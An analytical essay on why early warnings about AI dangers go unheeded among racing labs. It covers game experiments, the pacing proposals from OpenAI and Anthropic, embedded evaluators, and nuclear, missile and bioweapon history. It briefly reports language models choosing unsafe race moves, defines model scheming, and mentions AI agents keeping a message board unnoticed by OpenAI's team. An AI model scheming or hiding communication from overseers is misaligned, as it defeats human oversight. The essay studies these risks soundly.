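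Early warnings about AI are nowhere near that precise. Nobody can say how capable a model must be before a swarm of agents gets out of control, let alone to within 10%.

Warnings may also reveal that a danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups spent five rounds aiming for an uncertain threshold that averaged 100 tokens, then learned that it was around 150. They contributed much more in the second half, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after a fairly precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. So did 28% of the groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200.

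The late warning left the warned groups little room to catch up. By halfway they had contributed roughly 60 tokens, so they needed about 90 of the 100 the rules still allowed them to give. Lateness was only part of the problem. Even when groups knew from the first round that the threshold was exactly 150, more than a third fell short, apparently because the sacrifice was so large.

Nobody seems to have combined the two designs yet by having people race for a prize while they all face a possible disaster. The prize would probably make restraint harder than in the threshold games, where nobody gains by being first.

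### Language models in the same race

Executives may come to ask AI models for advice on strategy, or let AI agents make some of the moves. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company race, each against a copy of itself. The table compares them with the human players over the first five rounds. The last column shows which of five factors best predicted a player's next move: the rival's last move, the player's own last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk or the round number.

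| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players (a poor guide) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clear |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

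GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but unlike people's moves, its moves hardly depended on what its rival did. Some models changed their play with the level of risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The models also played much more uniformly than people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

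They also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. Several formal models predict that races with more companies are more dangerous. As companies were added, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither rate rose steadily. This is a weak test of the prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. With no personality assigned, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%).

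The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven may well do better, but they were not given the same test.

AI models showed a different kind of rigidity in a game with a shared disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five models played a threshold game much like the climate experiments. Four of them paid in roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk and the money was wasted. Several correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but this hardly changed what they paid.

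Cooperation between models can fail when they meet different partners. Groups in which models contributed exactly their fair share often missed the target because one partner stopped contributing in the last round. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built around games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the models failed to choose the socially beneficial action in 39% of cases.

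When a company asks a model for advice, how it describes itself may affect the answer more than how dangerous the race is. In some of their races, Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions about how much risk the company's executive liked to take. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's actual taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. If a model's advice matches its play, it is likely to tell an executive who sounds bold that the company should race.

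## Why might a rival disbelieve a true warning?

A developer that persuades its rivals to slow down keeps its lead or gains time to catch up, whether or not the danger it warns of is real. Its rivals know this, so they have reason to doubt a warning even when it is true.

A little doubt can make a true warning useless. In the earlier game, a joint pause can hold at the higher risks (30% and 40%) but not at the original ones (10% and 20%). Suppose one developer thinks the two pairs of figures equally likely and trusts the other to pause. Pausing too is its better choice only if it becomes at least 75% sure of the higher figures. The other developer then announces that the higher figures are right. If the listener knows the sender would never say this falsely, it can be certain. If it thinks the sender would also say this half the time when the risk was low, its confidence rises only to 67%,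 and it keeps racing. The warning fails whenever the listener thinks the sender would bluff more than a third of the time when the risk was low.

### Two labs with private alarms

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats this suspicion as an underappreciated cause of delay. It models two competing labs, each with an early warning system whose readings the other cannot see. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

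Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it can wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history, so it can stay the same after conditions change.

The earlier game illustrates how such a trap could sustain itself. A developer that is certain its rival will pause needs to be 75% sure of the danger before it pauses too. If it is only 90% sure its rival will pause, it needs to be 81% sure of the danger, and at 80% it needs to be 88% sure. If it is less than two-thirds sure its rival will pause, it won't pause however strong the evidence of danger. A developer that demands more certainty about the danger becomes less likely to pause, which gives its rival a reason to demand more certainty too.

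A lab might try to break the deadlock by publishing its alarming results and holding back the reassuring ones, so that its warning looks as severe as possible. In the model, this selective disclosure can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. Suppose a test always goes off when the danger is real and goes off one time in ten when it isn't. If a lab runs the test once and it goes off, a listener who initially thought the danger was 50% likely should now be 91% sure. But suppose the lab runs ten independent tests of this kind and publishes only the most alarming result. Even with no danger, at least one test would go off 65% of the time, so a listener who knows how the lab chose the result should be only 61% sure.

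The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A warning from the sender who bluffs half the time leaves the listener 67% sure that the danger is real. If the listener's own independent test, which is right 70% of the time, also indicates danger, the listener's confidence rises to 82%. That is enough for a pause, though neither the warning nor the test would have been enough alone. But the rivals best able to check a warning are probably those close behind, and Armstrong and colleagues found close races the most dangerous when everyone's capabilities are known.

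The paper also assesses whether current warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that no lab could gain by misreporting. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It states the evidence its claims rest on, which should leave a lab less room to decide afterwards how alarming a result is.

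A rival may also believe a warning and speed up anyway. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) starts from the fact that a lab can give a verified warning about a dangerous capability only after observing evidence of it, so the warning may also reveal that the lab has made progress. When the evidence of danger points to a strong enough competitive threat, the rival in the paper's model sometimes brings forward its next research investment, even though it knows the danger is real. Paying labs to report produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a narrower, confidential channel can greatly reduce that response.

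In Tan's model, a limited disaster could also speed up a player that rates its chances above its rival's. The disaster would substantially slow the race only if it changed the payoffs, for example by leading to liability for harm.

### The charge of regulatory capture

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the heads of the other leading companies endorsed the idea within hours, and much of the disbelief came from others. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules that should restrain it to its own advantage.

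The companies stood to gain. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, points out that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A voluntary slowdown could also delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. It would give overstretched companies time to recoup their spending, and a respectable excuse if their models had stopped improving.

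An executive can honestly fear a catastrophe and still prefer the safeguards that burden competitors the most. This makes a charge of self-interest hard to rebut, but the charge doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

The suggestion about stalled models looks weak. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, in data OpenAI published in November, a basic measure of its models' ability had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. But OpenAI would be unlikely to publish evidence of acceleration if it wanted an excuse for a plateau.

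The point about China is much harder to answer. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". So the person telling a Chinese developer that AI is dangerous also wants to restrict that developer's supply of chips. Amodei has reasons for both positions, including a fear that authoritarian governments will pull ahead if democracies slow down too much, but those reasons won't reassure the people he wants to hold back.

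Sacks's dare is only partly fair as a test of sincerity. In the game with the higher risks, a developer that is certain of the danger still races if it expects its rival to, so a company that doesn't stop unilaterally isn't necessarily bluffing. A smaller sacrifice reveals more, because a sincere company could bear to make it and a cynical one would rather not.

The companies say they have made such sacrifices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that pausing the training and evaluation of their top models in September had come at "a real competitive cost". Both companies were describing their own conduct, and outsiders can't easily check how much they gave up. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On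 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is broadly sympathetic to pacing but concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

Amodei's proposals for legislation are better evidence against the charge. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulators would more likely ask for one weak national rule and immunity for everyone who followed it. Still, large companies can more easily afford to comply with demanding laws than small ones can.

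### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the speedometer

To slow down together, companies each need a way to tell how fast the others are going. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

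OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures from an essay by Pachocki, the chief scientist. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next jump in capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits and not to cross the first until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a definite milestone.

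Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the numbers directly.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, in published data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

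OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although almost three years separate them. A cap at GPT-4's level would have barely affected most of what OpenAI achieved in that time. The problem of comparing companies seems easier to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one test set for every company.

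Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating. Unused progress could also accumulate and then take effect all at once when a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap on perplexity, since it would provide time and the industry could tighten the standard later. Pachocki himself said his proposal's weaknesses include its neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparison, so the two companies disagree less than the argument suggests.

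Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger of recursive self-improvement than perplexity does, but they require someone to look inside the company.

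Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but OpenAI published it anyway. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic responded with its own data. Each company now knows more about the other than it did in October, although each still evaluates its own work.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company that wants to keep its evidence secret can still show it to embedded evaluators, outsiders it trusts with secrets, and everyone else can rely on their judgement. In his September essay, Amodei said these evaluators should check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did.

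Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It adds that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should hold no shares in the company they assess.

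The first big test of the arrangement came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean a rival still can't check the evidence for itself. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

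A rival may have reason to doubt METR's word. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because a bank supervisor acts for the state, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

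METR has shown some independence of judgement. In a May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. But METR has much less power than a bank supervisor. It can embarrass Anthropic by disagreeing in public, though nothing in the arrangement lets it order the company to stop.

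*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts Basel III, the international rules for banks, to frontier AI. It proposes mandatory disclosure and an alarm that goes off when, for example, several labs cross a declared danger threshold within the same period. A rival would find it harder to dismiss this alarm as one competitor's manoeuvre, especially if its own models had helped set it off.

Other companies have done less than Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and companies that signed a White House accord later pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' September article also lists OpenAI as having agreed to embedded evaluators, but The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's November essay named no outside verifier. If only Anthropic lets evaluators stay,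 its rivals can learn from them whether Anthropic is slowing down, but Anthropic can learn nothing from them about its rivals.

Evaluators with full access could still miss a lot. To confirm that a company had slowed down, they would need to know what all its computers were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job so that auditors can separate work on new capabilities from everything else. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

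Evidence can also remain ambiguous after everyone has seen it. METR wrote in November that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. An evaluator with employee-like access may also see no more than an employee does. OpenAI's repair team didn't know about the agents' message board in July, and six visitors could easily have missed it too.

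## What did governments in earlier weapons races do with early warnings?

Governments had to judge disputed warnings during earlier weapons races, and their archives now show much of what they knew at the time. In 1945 and 1949, American scientists warned about weapons that their country was building or wanted to build. In the late 1950s, American generals and senators warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. In 1969, the United States gave up biological weapons. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them, then secretly built more.

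### The Franck Report

In June 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, was about a month from its first test. Seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, about what would come afterwards. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) accepted that the United States was ahead but argued that it could not keep its lead for long. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy would preserve that lead for a few years at most. The Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had uranium. A bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe either, because an enemy afraid of being outgunned might strike first.

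They predicted that a race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, and that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The estimate of three or four years was close. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In May 1945 the Soviet project's leaders had asked for only 400 more people at their main laboratory. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, many of them in uranium mines.

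Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to reveal the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and offer to renounce it under international supervision. They thought the only obstacle to agreement was a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, which would make the arms race a coordination game. To readers who thought agreement was hopeless, they argued that the United States should hide the bomb for as long as possible, since rivals who weren't sure it worked would be slower to build their own.

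A later, edited text of *The Franck Report* concedes a weakness in the second argument. Other nations might already know what the Americans were doing, and hiding it could deepen their mistrust. The Soviet Union did know. In October 1941, according to Holloway, a spy had passed Moscow a British report on how to build a bomb. The proposed demonstration on an island also had a weakness. If the race would begin the morning after the world learned that the bomb worked, the demonstration might have started it just as surely as Hiroshima did.

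The warning had little chance of changing the decision. On June 1, a committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without notice. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a cover note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save. He also argued that unless the United States used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. On June 16, the committee's scientific panel said it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

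The US government expected the bomb to help end the war, and it expected to be the only country with one for some years. Historians still argue about how much it wanted to impress Moscow as well as defeat Japan. The programme had itself begun in response to a warning about a rival. Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had pushed for it mainly because they feared a German bomb. That fear was mistaken, since Germany had decided not to attempt one on any serious scale. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. The forecast of the arms race was largely accurate, but it didn't change how the United States used the bomb.

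### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test shocked Washington, even though most atomic scientists had predicted it to within a year or so. On October 5, 1949, Lewis Strauss urged his four fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission to make a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, or Super, which he called "the way to stay ahead". This weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

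The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. None of the eight members present would endorse an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. They objected that its power had no upper limit and that nobody could use it without killing enormous numbers of civilians. They did think it was practical, and their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. The same report recommended producing more atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

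The obvious objection was that the Soviet Union would build the Super anyway. The six members in the committee's majority answered that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally, partly to set an example. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They pointed out that a country would have to test a Super before relying on it, and that other countries could probably detect the test without inspectors.

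The commissioners split three to two against the crash programme, and President Truman gave the matter to a committee of the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the commission's chairman. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two later presidents, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay in *The New York Review of Books*. The military chiefs told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon and that American restraint would not prevent it. On January 31, 1950, Truman met the committee for seven minutes. By one aide's account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded he said, "we have no choice". In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that he had told the commission to "continue its work".

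Truman had asked what the Soviet Union could do, but not what it would do if the United States offered to stop, or how much the United States would lose if it stopped and the Soviet Union didn't. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between his two options but should have had a third, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which needed only a little more work on the Fermi–Rabi idea. Nobody ever proposed it to him, partly because of secrecy. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, was advising on the bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. Bundy also suspects that Oppenheimer had come to dislike the hydrogen bomb's supporters so much that he preferred to oppose it outright rather than compromise.

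The Soviet evidence gives little reason to think the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates a special Soviet group on the hydrogen bomb, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, to June 1948, well over a year before Truman's decision. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the group was set up because reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs were so elaborate that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort. In fact, American theorists had been working on the Super for years at low priority.

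Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, thought an American renunciation would have achieved nothing. Moscow would have seen it as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, he says in a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, and would have pressed on either way. This counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example. Bundy notes that neither Oppenheimer nor his ally James Conant ever gave a solid reason for that hope. Sakharov's view counts less against Fermi and Rabi, because their pledge did not depend on Moscow believing in American goodwill. A Soviet test would have released the United States from it. Nobody proposed the pledge to Stalin, so his response is unknown.

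The case for restraint may not depend on whether the Soviet Union would also have held back. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had cheated. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, equal to 10 million tons of TNT, in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion but was no more powerful than the largest American atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955.

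In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union keeps to those dates and the United States starts its own crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. He estimates that the United States would then have had the weapon between September 1955 and April 1956, at worst about five months after the Soviet Union. That lag would hardly have mattered, since a country needs years to go from a first test to a useful stockpile. York thinks the Soviet Union would more likely have taken longer, perhaps until 1957 or 1958, without the American explosion of 1952. That explosion showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have held clues to how the design worked.

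Bundy accepts the technical argument but not the political one. He argues that a president who had stayed out of the race and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage at home, even if the country was perfectly safe. York also wrote with hindsight, knowing when both sides had tested their weapons. But his core argument, that the atomic stockpile meant the country could withstand being cheated, already appeared in the committee's October 1949 report. York thought the chance of an eventual agreement to ban the weapon was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

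### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears, boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. American officials worried that for a brief period around 1961, before the United States had put its own missiles in hardened sites, the Soviet Union might be able to destroy most American bombers on their unprotected airfields.

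The table shows the agencies' successive estimates of how many Soviet ICBM launchers would be ready in 1961. The first two rows come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, and the last comes from the intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Agencies' main estimate | Air Force's estimate |
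|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |

In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles. US intelligence agencies had first predicted that it would have 350 to 450 in mid-1963, and the Air Force had predicted 640. It actually had 91.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about deployment. The tests showed a powerful, reliable missile, so the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would build many of them. But the missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Its supercooled fuel could not be stored inside it, and each missile needed a great deal of support equipment. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

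Some evidence suggested, correctly, that the Soviet Union was not rushing to build missiles. A panel of American missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that this was not a crash programme. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find such a workforce. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force concluded that the searchers were missing the evidence. The CIA was more cautious, but its analysts also reasoned that finding no missiles did not mean there were none, according to the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed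 them.

The estimate of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual armed services. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and theirs were the closest to the truth. By June 1961 they put the number at "a few". An outsider who discounted every estimate that suited the agency behind it would have rejected the most accurate one as well as the least accurate.

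New evidence settled the argument over the missile gap. The first successful spy satellite brought back pictures in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was largely a bluff. By then the alarm had already had a political effect. Senators including John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had attacked the Eisenhower administration over the gap, and Kennedy and Johnson won the White House in November 1960. Whether Kennedy believed in the gap is still disputed. According to Military Wiki, the CIA briefed him on the competing estimates in July 1960, so he had reason for doubt, but the official forecast at the election was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers.

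Historians also disagree about how much the false alarm added to the American arsenal. Robert McNamara (1967) said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that the United States had 1,000 land-based missile launchers and another 656 on submarines. A critic in *The New York Review of Books* accused McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, of surrendering to the president on the missile gap and so speeding up the arms race. McNamara's own explanation was that a country must plan for the "worst plausible case". That rule makes sense if a government thinks underestimating an enemy could be fatal and overestimating one would only waste money. It also means the government will demand much less proof for a warning about a rival than for a warning about its own weapons. In 1950 Truman acted on the possibility of a Soviet Super, while the Super's opponents had to show that restraint would be safe.

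### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing for this for years, and he sent his case to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. He argued that the weapons were slow, because people take days to fall ill, and that they depended on the weather. The United States could also answer an attack with nuclear weapons. His main argument was that biological weapons were cheap, so if American scientists perfected them, they would show poorer countries how to threaten American cities without the expense of a nuclear programme.

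The usual argument for staying ahead worked in reverse for biological weapons. A lead in hydrogen bombs might last a few years because the bombs were so hard to build, but a lead in biological weapons would mainly have helped whoever copied it. The country with the largest nuclear arsenal also had the least to gain from a cheap alternative. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone attacked the United States with germs, he would respond with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had made much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier, saying that the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

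Historians differ on which reason mattered most. Secret American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread living agents over very large areas, which casts doubt on the claim that the weapons had little military value. Officials may have given up the weapons because they worked and others could copy them. Nixon also had a political motive. Protesters were attacking American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and giving up germ warfare was a popular gesture that required little sacrifice from him.

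The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

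In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but later led the research that disproved it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

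Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. Sakharov had predicted much the same reaction if the Americans renounced the hydrogen bomb. American intelligence may have made things worse by feeding Moscow false reports of secret biological weapons work to waste Soviet effort. It is unclear how much the deception mattered, because Soviet military scientists had their own reasons for wanting a bigger programme.

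### How much did the United States really give up?

In the same announcement, Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile because the armed forces still thought it useful for deterring a Soviet chemical attack. Renouncing biological weapons meant closing plants and losing jobs, so it meets the definition of heeding a warning. But those losses were small and the government thought it could do without the weapons, so the case is weak evidence of what a government would do with an advantage it thought decisive.

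The Soviet programme shows that a promise is worth little when nobody can check it. It also supports part of York's argument. For almost two decades the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of weapons that the United States had given up, but this did not bring it victory, because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. The deterrent could not prevent accidents, however, and a worse leak than the one at Sverdlovsk could have killed people far beyond the Soviet Union.

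When the superpowers did accept limits on something they both valued, each could detect the other's violations. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty needed no inspectors, because such explosions are hard to hide. Bundy noted in 1982 that it had lasted almost twenty years. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi had proposed relying on the same kind of detection. By 1963, though, both sides had the hydrogen bomb, and the treaty let them go on testing underground.

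## When have competing companies ignored warnings, and when have they acted?

Companies usually answer to a government that can bind their rivals too, whereas nobody could make the United States or the Soviet Union give up a weapon. Companies might therefore be expected to handle warnings better, and some have. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, agreed to stop making them, though only after 14 years. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. But the companies behind leaded petrol and the Boeing 737 MAX continued despite warnings from scientists or their own staff.

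### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too soon. GM began selling the additive in 1923 and set up the Ethyl company with Standard Oil of New Jersey the next year. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* quotes a Roman engineer on the effects of lead fumes on the body.

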